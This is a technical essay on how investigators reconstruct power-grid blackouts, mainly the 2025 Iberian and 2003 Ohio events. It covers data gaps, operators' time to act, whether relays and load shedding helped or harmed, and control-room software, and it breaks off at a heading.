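Recorded data may not show which event came first, as with the Badajoz trips. When the first trip occurred, the PMU reading for the 400-kilovolt grid was 435.4 kilovolts. Spanish plants had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so the reading was above the limit for only some of them. But a PMU calculates each value from a short stretch of the waveform, and the panel warned that the reading might already include the rise caused by the loss of generation. The reading therefore cannot establish whether the voltage tripped the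 plant or the plant's trip pushed the voltage that high.

In WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), Paul McArdle quotes the panel's broader caveat that the exact order of many events was hard to determine, because they happened so close together and the clocks did not agree closely enough, and that some trips might be missing altogether. This is a reason to be wary of any claim that a particular plant was the first to fail within the last few seconds.

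There were also too few PMUs to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the half hour before the blackout, according to Digital Substation. The panel did trace the 12:03 oscillation to an area of southern Spain, but sparse coverage makes it harder to tell the plant driving an oscillation from neighbouring plants that are only responding to it. Outside analysts had even less data. A team at NREL, a U.S. national energy laboratory, found that the PMUs closest to the trouble were offline, and used frequency data from across Europe and voltage data from Portugal and Italy. They graded their findings by how much confidence the data allowed, which would be a good practice for official inquiries too.

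Without a fault record, investigators cannot say whether a plant disconnected because the voltage exceeded its legal limit or because someone had set its protection too tightly, so they cannot tell whether the problem lay with voltage control or with the plant's owner. They also cannot simulate what a correct setting would have done there, because they know neither the actual setting nor the voltage it responded to. The panel found at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements, Digital Substation reports, but nobody can tell how many of the unrecorded trips also did.

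The main conclusion holds despite the missing records. Disconnections, whatever their causes, removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further. The missing records mostly make it harder to determine who should fix what.

To shorten the next inquiry, the panel recommended more PMUs, a permanent framework for sharing data, and a standard procedure for saving a snapshot of the European grid model straight after a major event. With that snapshot, the Comillas professors would not have had to build their own starting point. The panel also wanted system operators, distribution companies and generators to hold joint drills that test, among other things, whether they can deliver standardised data within 24 hours. All its recommendations are voluntary.

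Investigators sometimes cannot explain an event until a similar one occurs. In 2003 several gas turbines in New York City tripped, and investigators could not find the cause. In 2007 nine generators tripped across three states, but few people noticed because customers lost only 37 megawatts. Investigators had asked for data from the whole eastern grid, so they saw that the same New York turbines had tripped or cut their output during the small dip in frequency. According to Cummings, the turbines' controls were too sensitive to frequency changes, which also accounted for the 2003 trips. The European panel has recommended that system operators and distribution companies check every unexpected generator trip in normal operation.

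## Separating the slow phase from the fast cascade

Once investigators have a timeline, they can work out when operators lost the ability to change the outcome. They then have little reason to blame an operator for not acting during a 20-second cascade, or to excuse an hour of inaction beforehand because the cascade was fast.

### The time-available test

The test compares the time available to operators with the time they needed. The time available runs from the first sign operators could have recognised to the point of no return, the latest moment at which a particular action could have taken effect and still stopped the cascade. The time needed covers noticing the sign, working out what it means, choosing an action, carrying it out, and waiting for the equipment to respond.

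Operators could have changed the outcome only if the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return was at least as long as the time they needed to act. The slow phase therefore ends at the last moment when they could have started acting and still finished before the point of no return.

Investigators can find *T* by simulating the action at later and later times until it no longer prevents the blackout. They seldom test more than one or two of these times, so their reports usually give only a range. The best evidence for *N* is how long the same control room took to do a similar task that day. *S* is the hardest to agree on because people differ over what an operator should have recognised.

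*T* and *N* both depend on the action. Operators may need a minute to switch a device but more than an hour to start a power station, so the same blackout can have different deadlines for different actions.

### Ohio 2003: one hour

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, was importing about a fifth of the 12,080 megawatts its customers were using. It had lost a large generator near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, at 13:31. The investigators' simulations showed that at 15:05 the grid could still survive any single failure.

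At 15:05:41 the Harding–Chamberlin line, one of several 345-kilovolt lines that fed Cleveland, touched an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. No customer lost power, but the grid was no longer N-1 secure, because losing the Hanna–Juniper line next would push another line past its emergency limit, and losing the Perry nuclear unit would overload two lines. Under the 30-minute rule, FirstEnergy had until 15:35 to reduce the flows, but its alarm software had failed and its operators did not know that the line had tripped.

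The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree at 15:32:03, 26 minutes after the first trip, so an operator who had noticed the first loss immediately and then used the full half hour would have been too late. Its flow moved to other lines, raising the load on the Star–South Canton line from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating. That line tripped for the last time at 15:41:35, also because of a tree.

The weaker 138-kilovolt lines then began to overload and sag, and twelve had tripped by 15:59. At 16:05:57, just over an hour after Harding–Chamberlin tripped, the Sammis–Star line tripped, which cut the 345-kilovolt path from eastern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force dates the start of the uncontrollable cascade to that trip.

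The fast phase lasted about seven minutes. Relatively few lines tripped in the first three minutes, but after 16:08:59 the rate rose steeply, partly because relays reacted to overloads as if they were short circuits. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

### What load shedding in Ohio could have done

According to the Task Force, only disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented this. Its investigators modelled the action at two points.

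Shedding 500 megawatts before 15:41 would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of its nominal value. The investigators considered 95% the lowest acceptable voltage in that area. The Star–South Canton line might have tripped anyway, since it had already touched a tree twice, but in the model Sammis–Star would not have tripped later. Just before 16:05:57, it would have taken 1,500 megawatts of load shedding to raise the voltage from 90.8% to 95.9% and reduce the load on Sammis–Star from 120% to 101% of its rating.

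Waiting 25 minutes had therefore tripled the amount to 1,500 megawatts. That was still only about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and less than a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

The Task Force concludes in one passage that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but says in another that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for even a large load shed to make a difference. The later deadline comes from a model in which the load is already absent, so it leaves out the time needed to disconnect it. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect customers remotely at only a few breakers. Elsewhere it had to call staff out. The point of no return therefore probably lay between 15:46 and 16:05:57, and the earlier end is more realistic given how FirstEnergy was equipped.

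MISO, the regional body that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, took about 12 minutes, from 15:29 to 15:41, to correct the status of a line in its software and get a usable contingency analysis. If FirstEnergy had noticed the first trip at once and needed the same 12 minutes for diagnosis, it would have understood the danger by about 15:18, leaving 23 minutes to disconnect 500 megawatts. In fact, its operators did not realize their grid was in trouble until around 15:45. By then they needed to disconnect 1,500 megawatts in 21 minutes, mostly without remote control. So the hour was long enough for a control room that could monitor its grid, but FirstEnergy's slow phase had probably ended by the time its operators understood the situation.

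Cutting scheduled power transfers also failed the test. At 15:35, the neighbouring utility AEP asked its own regional coordinator, PJM, to cut them by 350 megawatts. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes, so this one would have taken effect at about 16:05 at the earliest, as the cascade was starting. The investigators also found that these transfers had little effect on the overloaded lines.

### Iberia 2025: about 80 seconds

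At 12:30 on 28 April 2025, the Spanish grid looked calmer than it had for half an hour. Its second large oscillation had died away at 12:22, and voltages on the 400-kilovolt network were between 410 and 420 kilovolts and falling. At 12:32:00 they started to rise almost everywhere at once. The table takes its times from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), an English version of its committee's findings, and its amounts of lost generation from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides.

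| Time | Seconds after 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage starts to rise; 413 kilovolts at the Olmedilla substation |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | Transformer near Granada trips and 355 MW is lost; Olmedilla is at 428 kilovolts |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Plants near Badajoz start to trip, 727 MW in all |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Another 928 MW trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:18.4 | 78 | A plant trips at 443.8 kilovolts, above the level that plants must withstand |
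| 12:33:19.6 | 80 | Imports from France peak at 3,807 MW; Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.6 | 81 | Frequency passes 49 hertz and automatic load shedding of customers begins |
| 12:33:21.5 | 82 | The last alternating-current line to France opens |
| 12:33:22.0 | 82 | Frequency passes 48 hertz, the last of six load-shedding steps |
| 12:33:24.0 | 84 | The direct-current link to France stops |
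| 12:33:29.7 | 90 | The last generating unit trips and Spain's mainland grid is dead |

The plants behind the Granada transformer alone had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The government committee considered that further disconnections were to be expected from 12:33:18.4, because voltages had passed the level generators were required to withstand. The point of no return therefore probably came no later than 12:33:18, 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise.

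The shunt reactors were the remaining defence. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Some were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. The Government of Spain lists eight such disconnections between 12:04 and 12:24, but the list is probably incomplete, since EPRI counted 17 in one ten-minute period that day. After the voltage began to rise again, operators connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28, including three of the eight on the government's list.

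The same switching shows how fast the control room could work. The first large oscillation started at 12:03, and operators disconnected the first reactor at 12:04. The committee gives these times only to the minute, so the reaction took up to two minutes, and one minute is a fair middle estimate. When voltages began to climb after 12:22, operators made the first connection about four minutes later. They made all five connections in about two minutes, or roughly half a minute each.

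The operators also needed time to notice the voltage rise. Olmedilla's voltage rose 15 kilovolts in 57 seconds, or about 0.26 kilovolts a second. Swings of nearly 5 kilovolts had been normal even in the quiet hours before dawn, so the rise would have stood out only after about 19 seconds.

| Step | Clock time |
|---|---|
| Voltage begins to rise | 12:32:00 |
| Rise exceeds ordinary variation (5 kilovolts) | 12:32:19 |
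| First large loss of generation | 12:32:57 |
| Latest plausible point of no return | 12:33:18 |
| First reactor connected, if operators were as quick as at 12:03 | 12:33:19 |

On these figures, the operators would have connected one reactor as Spain was falling out of step. If they had reacted in ten seconds, they could have connected perhaps two or three before 12:33:18. An alarm at Spain's legal limit of 435 kilovolts would have been of little use. By Red Eléctrica's account, the grid was still below that limit at 12:33:00, so the alarm would have come at most 18 seconds before the point of no return. Software would not have helped with the diagnosis either, because EPRI notes that contingency analysis tools typically run every five to fifteen minutes, and the whole event could fit between two runs.

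The overvoltage that caused Spain's blackout was too brief to count as a violation on ENTSO-E's scale for classifying grid incidents, which requires high voltage to last more than 30 seconds. According to gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the panel's final report, Spain spent 16 seconds above 110% of nominal voltage.

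Automatic switching could have connected a reactor before the first large loss. Suppose a controller at Olmedilla had connected one ten seconds after the voltage passed 420 kilovolts. At the observed rate, the voltage would have reached 420 at 12:32:27 and the reactor would have come on at 12:32:37, some 20 seconds before the loss. This illustration assumes a steady rise and a reactor that was free to connect, and it does not show that the idle reactors would have been enough. France's system operator, RTE, already switches about half of its reactors and capacitors automatically, according to EPRI, and the panel has recommended that others do the same.

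T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that there was very little time to act because the root causes unfolded within seconds. The reactor times support that conclusion for the last minute and a half, but they do not show whether anyone could have acted earlier.

### Other blackouts by time available

The times below are rounded, and each first sign is the earliest event that the control room had a realistic chance of recognising.

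| Event | First sign | Point of no return | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | Lightning trips two lines, 20:37 | City loses its last link to neighbours, about 21:29 | About 50 minutes |
| Continental Europe, 2006 | A neighbouring operator warns of a line's limit, 21:41 | A switching step overloads that line, 22:10 | About 30 minutes |
| Italy, 2003 | First Swiss line trips, 03:01 | Second Swiss line trips, 03:25 | 24 minutes |
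| Arizona and southern California, 2011 | A major line trips, 15:27 | San Diego loses its last link, 15:38 | About 10 minutes |
| Great Britain, 2019 | Lightning strikes a line, 16:52:33 | Automatic load shedding, 16:53:49 | About 75 seconds |
| Western North America, 2 July 1996 | A line trips after touching a tree, 14:24 | Voltage collapses in Idaho, 14:25 | Under a minute |

In Great Britain, load shedding worked and the grid survived, so the last column of that row gives the time operators had to prevent customer disconnections, not a blackout.

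No event in the table falls between about one and ten minutes. With so few cases this could be chance, but it fits the two mechanisms. Operators usually have minutes when lines overload, heat up and sag, but they have seconds when voltage or frequency moves and generators disconnect in response. Ohio belongs with the events near the top and Iberia with the two at the bottom.

The longer intervals were not always long enough, and only New York's was clearly longer than the 30 minutes that the North American rule allowed operators. Acting quickly was also not enough in Italy, which finished reducing its imports about four minutes before the second line tripped, but by too little to prevent the trip.

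### Where to start the clock

The 78 seconds for Iberia are counted from 12:32:00, but critics of the system operator start much earlier. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reports that Sara Aagesen Muñoz, the minister who chaired the government's inquiry, argued that earlier voltage control could have avoided the point of no return. The Spanish utilities' association, aelēc, commissioned a study that starts further back, with how much equipment was available. Strategic Energy quotes Jorge Antonio González Sánchez, an energy specialist who agrees with the study and puts the capacity to absorb reactive power that day at 4,900 megavars out of a total of 13,000.

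These positions are easier to compare if each possible action has its own deadline. Counting back from 12:33:18 gives the following.

| Action | Time needed | Latest start | What was known by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a reactor by hand | About a minute | 12:32:18 | Voltage up by about 5 kilovolts |
| Start the quickest gas plant in the south | 90 minutes | 11:03 | Larger voltage swings since 10:30; small oscillations |
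| Replace a plant that broke down on 27 April | Several hours from cold | Early on 28 April | The plant had been unavailable since 19:47 the evening before |
| Automate the reactors | Months or years | Long before 2025 | Repeated high voltage in earlier years |

The half hour of oscillations before the blackout was too short to start a gas plant. The fastest unit Red Eléctrica could find in the south needed an hour and a half, and it was still hot after shutting down at 09:00. At 12:26 Red Eléctrica confirmed the unit for 14:00. If it had called at 12:03, when the first large oscillation began, the unit would have come on at about 13:30, an hour after the blackout.

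Hydroelectric stations can start in minutes, so there was time to bring them online from 12:03. EPRI asks why Red Eléctrica did not do so and found no explanation in the reports published by then. The question is fair, even though two generating companies paid for the review. It was also physically possible to connect more reactors between 12:22 and 12:32. But voltages were falling by 12:30, and they had briefly dropped below 375 kilovolts in Extremadura during both oscillations. Adding reactors then would have made any further dip worse.

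Operators had far more time to act the evening before. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten large power stations to control voltage on 28 April, and one in the south-west dropped out at 19:47 on the 27th. At 20:36 Red Eléctrica arranged for another unit to control voltage in Andalusia, but only from midnight to 02:00. The blackout came almost 17 hours after the breakdown, which was ample time to start a replacement. A planner could have done this without predicting a blackout, by keeping to the original plan.

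Earlier signs left more time to act but were less clear. The voltage was clearly rising at 12:32:19, when almost no time was left, whereas the signs were ambiguous at 11:03, when there was still enough time to bring in a gas plant. Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* lists voltage variations at a plant in Cáceres at 09:10 and a hydroelectric trip at about 10:40. The government committee found that transmission voltages stayed within Spain's legal range until 12:30. Companies also told it of unstable voltages on 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April, none of which ended in a blackout. With hindsight, Red Eléctrica described the disconnection of some railway transformers that morning as a "prelude" to what happened elsewhere.

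A fixed rule for choosing the start time would give interested parties less discretion. The most defensible rule is to start timing when the grid stops being N-1 secure, because from then on operators have a duty to act even if nothing else goes wrong. In Ohio, this happened at 15:05:41. The Task Force could therefore rule out conditions before 15:05 as direct causes while still criticising FirstEnergy for planning so badly that the grid had very little margin.

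For Iberia the equivalent moment is harder to find. EPRI points out that ordinary contingency analysis models the protection and control of modern plants poorly, so a study might have rated the grid secure at 12:31 and missed that one trip would set off others. EPRI found nothing in the reports available to it, including the panel's factual report of October 2025, on what Red Eléctrica's analysis tools displayed that morning. Without that record, an outsider cannot tell whether the control room had a usable warning at 11:00 or whether the first clear sign came at 12:32.

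## Testing whether automatic actions helped or harmed

Inquiries often say that relays and safety nets "operated correctly" in the fast phase of a blackout, which can mean three different things:

- The device worked as set. It acted at the limit and after the delay that engineers had chosen.
- The setting was right for the equipment. The limit matched what the line or machine could withstand.
- The action was good for the grid. The rest of the network was better off afterwards.

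Investigators use the fault record and the relay's settings to check whether the relay worked as set, and equipment ratings to check whether the setting was right. To judge the effect on the grid, they usually have to simulate the event with and without the action. A safety net doesn't protect a particular machine, so investigators instead check whether its settings suited its intended purpose.

Automatic actions in the same blackout can be judged very differently. On 2 July 1996, a line touched a tree, and a faulty relay in Wyoming tripped the healthy line next to it. The Jim Bridger scheme then shut down two generating units as designed, but the western grid still broke up.

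### Backup relays in 2003

The most common protection on a transmission line is the distance relay, which divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes three zones in each relay. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips at once. Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the far end and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case the next line's own protection fails.

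Because zone 3 reaches so far, it trips at a higher impedance than the other two zones, and very heavy load can lower a line's apparent impedance to that level without a short circuit. Just before the Sammis–Star line tripped, it was carrying about 120% of its rating, and the voltage at the Star substation was about 91% of nominal. If the 120% refers to current, the apparent impedance was about a quarter lower than at full load and normal voltage. Reactive power on the line was also almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. The zone 3 relay tripped the line although there was no fault, and the Task Force concluded that it "operated as it was designed to do".

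The relay therefore worked as set, but the setting was poor. Zone 3 should not trip a line in a typical emergency, and an overloaded conductor usually takes minutes to overheat, so it does not need protection that acts within seconds. The trip also harmed the grid by starting the cascade.

It is harder to say how much difference the relay made. After Sammis–Star tripped, the grid settled and held for about three minutes. At 16:09:06 another zone 3 relay tripped the East Lima–Fostoria Central line, where the voltage had dropped to 80%. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area then jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts. The Task Force found that such trips sped up the cascade and left operators less time to respond. This is weaker than a claim that the relays caused the blackout. Sammis–Star was loaded above its emergency rating and might have sagged into a tree anyway, and FirstEnergy's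 operators had made little use of the previous 20 minutes.

Automatic low-voltage load shedding, which FirstEnergy lacked, could have used the extra time better. In the investigators' model, it might have acted by 16:09:06 and removed enough load to reduce or eliminate the later overloads.

Similar relay behaviour also helped to stop the cascade. When a surge of power flowed from Pennsylvania through New York towards Michigan, relays on the lines into New York reacted to it as they would to a fault and tripped the lines. This helped to cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed up. The trips helped the grid to the south and west but harmed New York, so any verdict on them has to specify which part of the grid it covers.

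### The overvoltage chain in Spain

In Spain in 2025, relays responded to high voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to the power they delivered. For a plant delivering *P* megawatts at power factor *pf*, the reactive power in megavars is *P* × tan(arccos *pf*). At a power factor of 0.98 the multiplier is 0.203, so a 355-megawatt plant absorbs about 72 megavars. If the plant trips, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises at neighbouring plants.

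The actual loss near Granada was more than twice as large. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports 165 megavars, which corresponds to a power factor of about 0.91. The transformers between the plants and the grid probably accounted for part of this, since they also absorb reactive power.

When the transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid there rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424, or about one kilovolt for every 27 megavars. At that ratio, losing 72 megavars would have raised it by less than three kilovolts. The ratio holds only for that place and moment. It also includes the effect of the lines heading north, which carried less power after the trip and so consumed less reactive power.

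Operating at a fixed power factor also raised the voltage without any trips. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that large renewable plants absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power when they cut their output by about 500 megawatts just after 12:32. The table shows this reduction alongside the trips that followed.

| Time | Event | Power lost (MW) | Absorption lost (megavars) |
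|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 | About 100, calculated |
| 12:32:57 | Granada transformer trips | 355 | 165, recorded |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip | 727 | 202, recorded |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip | 928 | About 190, if at 0.98 |

The grid lost roughly 650 megavars of absorption in 78 seconds. Conventional power stations should have made up for some of this, but they absorbed less than expected. The Spanish government's inquiry found that some were even producing reactive power, according to Enlit World. The rules required only that 9 of a station's 12 samples in an hour be in line with the reference value, and didn't specify how quickly it had to react.

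### Why plants tripped below the limit

The 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at 418 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, below Spain's upper limit of 435, but the relay was measuring the voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. Transformers have taps that adjust their voltage ratio to keep the lower side near its target as the grid voltage changes. Red Eléctrica inferred that the taps were still set for the low voltages during the oscillations a few minutes earlier.

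Suppose the tap gave 220 kilovolts on the lower side when the grid was at 380. If the grid then rose to 418 with the tap unchanged, the lower side would reach 242 kilovolts, 110% of nominal, and a relay set to 110% would trip. Tap changers typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so they could not have kept up with the rise. The tap figures are invented, but the European panel also found overvoltage trips on the plant side of transformers.

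The Granada trip harmed the grid, although the relay probably worked as set. It is unclear whether the setting was right for the equipment, because the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side may really have been too high for it. Red Eléctrica called the trip incorrect because the rules apply at the point where the plant connects to the transmission grid. The trip could have been incorrect under those rules and still have protected the plant from a voltage that the plant's own tap position had created.

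The case against some other plants is clearer. Under a 2020 ministerial order, newer plants connected to the 220-kilovolt grid must withstand 253 kilovolts for at least an hour. The owner of a 37.5-megawatt solar plant in Cáceres reported a lower tripping voltage to Red Eléctrica. Other plants tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass, according to Power Magazine. Red Eléctrica also criticised owners who had set their relays right at the limit. The rules set the voltage a plant must withstand but do not require it to disconnect above that.

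The European panel also found settings below the required limits. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, goes further, saying grid voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18. That claim is slightly too strong, given the ambiguous reading of 435.4 kilovolts at the first Badajoz trip.

Alalem Albustami and Taha simulated ways to stop this kind of chain. They took standard test grids with a large share of renewable generation, applied the event predicted to cause the most trips, and counted how many other plants tripped within a second. The simulated relays acted once the voltage had been above 110% for a twentieth of a second.

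| Change | 39-bus test grid | North-eastern US model | British model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Relays wait 0.2 seconds | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| A reactor replaces each tripped plant's absorption | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Longer delays made a large difference on only one grid, while voltage control by the plants almost stopped the chain of trips on all three. When the researchers removed the overvoltage relays, only three plants on the first grid and one on each of the other two reached the tripping condition. So the trips themselves caused most of the overvoltage in the simulations.

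These grids are not models of Spain, and they have no tap changers. Portugal offers some real-world support, since its wind and solar plants above one megawatt help control voltage and Bialek notes that none tripped there before 12:33:18. But the voltage rise began in Spain, so the two countries did not face the same conditions.

### Load shedding that saved grids

Automatic load shedding works best when part of a grid separates and is suddenly short of power. The European cases show how much load may have to be shed.

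| Event | Lowest frequency (hertz) | Load disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 4 November 2006 | About 49.0 | About 17,000 MW of customers and 1,600 MW of pumps |
| North-western Europe, 8 January 2021 | 49.74 | 1,700 MW of interruptible load |
| Iberia, 24 July 2021 | About 48.7 | Roughly 4,000 MW of customers |

In 2006, operators coordinated a switching step badly, setting off a cascade that split the continental grid into three. The western part lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports. Another 10,900 megawatts of generation then tripped there, accounting for more than half of the shortage. Much of that generation was wind power that disconnected as the frequency fell. Relays shed enough load to stop the fall at 49 hertz, and operators rejoined the three parts within 40 minutes.

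The January 2021 split was much milder. Imai, Novosel and colleagues, who give the year as 2019, report that the western part recovered after it cut interruptible load and activated 504 megawatts of automatic reserves. The load cut was mostly factories that had agreed to this in advance, so ordinary households kept their power. The eastern part had too much power, and cutting 975 megawatts of generation stopped its frequency from rising.

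In July 2021, a fire in southern France led to the loss of the lines to Spain while Iberia was importing electricity. Load shedding prevented a blackout in Iberia that day, but it failed to prevent one in 2025.

In the 2003 North American blackout, the large island that formed in the north-east was short of power and soon broke up. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power, as did about half of the load in western New York. The Task Force attributes these areas' survival to fast load shedding combined with enough local generation, so load shedding alone does not explain it.

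### Safety nets that failed

An automatic scheme can be sensible for its grid and still fail because it acts too late. On 22 December 1982, strong winds in California brought down a tower on a 500-kilovolt line, and it fell onto a parallel line. A scheme should then have split the western grid into two planned islands and tripped generators in the north-west. According to the Task Force, a faulty communication channel delayed the signal, and the backup scheme failed because its relay settings did not allow for such large power flows. The grid instead broke into four islands, and customers lost 12,350 megawatts of supply.

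On 10 August 1996, a similar separation scheme was out of service when the western grid again broke into four islands and lost about 28,000 megawatts of load. Investigators estimated that the scheme would have kept the loss below 7,200 megawatts. That estimate depends on the scheme working properly, which its predecessor had not done in 1982. The estimated reduction is so large, though, that even an imperfect scheme would probably have been worth having.

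When India's northern region separated from the rest of the grid on 30 July 2012, it lost about 5,800 megawatts of imports. According to the Ministry of Power's committee, the region's load-shedding relays should have been able to disconnect about 4,000 megawatts of load when frequency was low and another 6,000 when it fell rapidly. That would have been more than enough, but the relays shed far too little and the region's grid collapsed.

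Automatic safety nets can also act too slowly. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an island blacks out completely if its frequency changes by more than one hertz per second. An island with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy reaches that rate if it is short of six gigawatts. In South Australia in 2016, the frequency fell at roughly six hertz per second after the link to Victoria tripped, and load shedding could not keep up.

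In the 2025 Iberian blackout, frequency fell from 49 to 48 hertz in 1.4 seconds, about 0.7 hertz per second, so speed alone does not explain the failure. Pumps at hydroelectric stations disconnected first, about 2,000 megawatts at 49.5 hertz and 588 more at 49.3. Starting at 49 hertz, relays disconnected customers, including 1,402 megawatts of industrial load connected directly to the transmission grid. Red Eléctrica found that all these transmission-level relays acted at the right frequency and on time. It could not judge the distribution companies' relays because the companies supplied too little data.

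The shortage of power resulted from the overvoltage, which load shedding could not fix. Disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The load shedding slightly worsened a situation that was already lost, and the fault was the lack of a safety net for high voltage.

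The alternating-current lines to France opened once Iberia had fallen out of step, which protected France and left live lines that could be used to restart Spain's grid. The direct-current link to France worked as set but added to Iberia's power shortage. Operators had switched it to constant power half an hour earlier to damp the oscillations, so it kept exporting 1,000 megawatts.

### How load shedding disconnects rooftop solar

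Load-shedding relays usually sit in substations and disconnect whole feeders, the local lines that supply a few streets or a village. Everything on the feeder goes off, including rooftop solar panels. The table uses invented numbers for three feeders on a sunny day.

| Feeder | Customers use (MW) | Rooftop solar produces (MW) | Drawn from the grid (MW) | Effect of disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
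| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | Shortage shrinks by 10 MW |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 | Shortage shrinks by 10 MW |
| C | 15 | 20 | −5 | Shortage grows by 5 MW |

Cutting feeder A or feeder B relieves the grid equally, but cutting B disconnects three times as much consumption. *Optimization-based Framework for Selecting Under-frequency Load Shedding Parameters* (2024) notes that conventional schemes do not adjust to this problem. Cutting feeder C is worse because it was exporting power. *Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders under high penetration of distributed generation* (2022) points out that the output of small generators also varies unpredictably, so a planner cannot know in advance how much relief cutting a given feeder will provide.

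One remedy is reverse-power blocking, which stops a relay from disconnecting a feeder that is exporting. It would keep C connected but would not distinguish A from B. According to Power Magazine, the European panel recommended live data on power flows down to the feeder and load-shedding schemes that take small generators into account, with reverse-power blocking as one option. In Iberia, nobody can say how much solar power the load shedding removed, because there are no records from distribution companies.

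### What separates a rescue from harm

| Automatic action | Worked as set? | Right setting? | Good for the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 3 relay on Sammis–Star, 2003 | Yes | No | No |
| Separation scheme, western North America, 1982 | No, too late | Not for the backup | Little help |
| Load shedding, western Europe, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Load shedding, northern India, 2012 | Mostly not | Enough on paper | Too little to help |
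| Overvoltage relay near Granada, 2025 | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Overvoltage relay in Cáceres, 2025 | Probably | No | No |
| Load shedding, Spain, 2025 | Yes on the transmission grid | Only for a power shortage | No |

The automatic actions that rescued a grid reduced the problem that had triggered them. Low frequency means too little power, and disconnecting customers reduces the shortage, so the next relay is less likely to act. Harmful trips shifted the problem to other equipment. Tripping an overloaded line puts more load on neighbouring lines, and tripping a plant that absorbs reactive power raises the voltage at nearby plants. Spain's load shedding reduced the power shortage but increased the overvoltage.

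Even the right kind of action can fail if generators disconnect before it has finished. In 2006, load shedding had to cover more lost generation than lost imports. In Texas in February 2021, Imai and colleagues report, automatic load shedding was set to start at 59.3 hertz, while more generators would have tripped after nine minutes below 59.4. The frequency stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds without reaching 59.3. If it had stayed there another five minutes, more generators would have started to disconnect before any load-shedding relay had acted. Operators cut customers off by hand, and the frequency recovered in time.

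A plant's owner can check whether its relay works as set and whether the setting suits the equipment. Whether a trip would harm the grid depends on the neighbouring plants, their relays and their reactive power, and system operators often lack this information. With only transmission-side measurements, Alalem Albustami and Taha's method lacked the data to judge 98% of the plants. With voltage readings from inside the plants, it could rule out a second trip in 110 of 185 possible events.

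## Checking whether alarms and control software worked

Relays act on measurements from their own equipment, but operators learn almost everything they know about the grid through software. If that software stops, or displays old readings as if they were current, operators can make sensible decisions based on conditions that have since changed. Investigators therefore have to establish both what the grid was doing and what the control-room screens showed at each point in the timeline.

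### From measurements to warnings

Devices in substations read voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls these devices, usually every few seconds but sometimes every few minutes, and brings the readings to the control room. If a communication link fails, the last value may stay on the screen and look like a steady measurement.

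The EMS checks each reading against limits and expected states, and raises an alarm when a breaker opens or a line exceeds its limit. Operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they tend to take a lack of alarms as a sign that nothing has changed, but there are also no alarms when the alarm system has stopped working.

The EMS also uses breaker positions to determine which lines are in service. The state estimator combines this information with the measurements, and contingency analysis starts from the estimator's result.

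An error in the network model can stop both the state estimator and contingency analysis. Suppose two identical lines together carry 600 megawatts between two substations. One trips, but the model still shows it in service. The measurements then show 600 megawatts on one line and none on the other, while the model implies 300 on each. No set of voltages fits both the measurements and the model, so the estimator gives a poor solution or none, and contingency analysis has no reliable starting point. The specialist who maintains the estimator will see the error, but an operator may notice only that the list of warnings has stopped changing.

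### FirstEnergy's alarm failure

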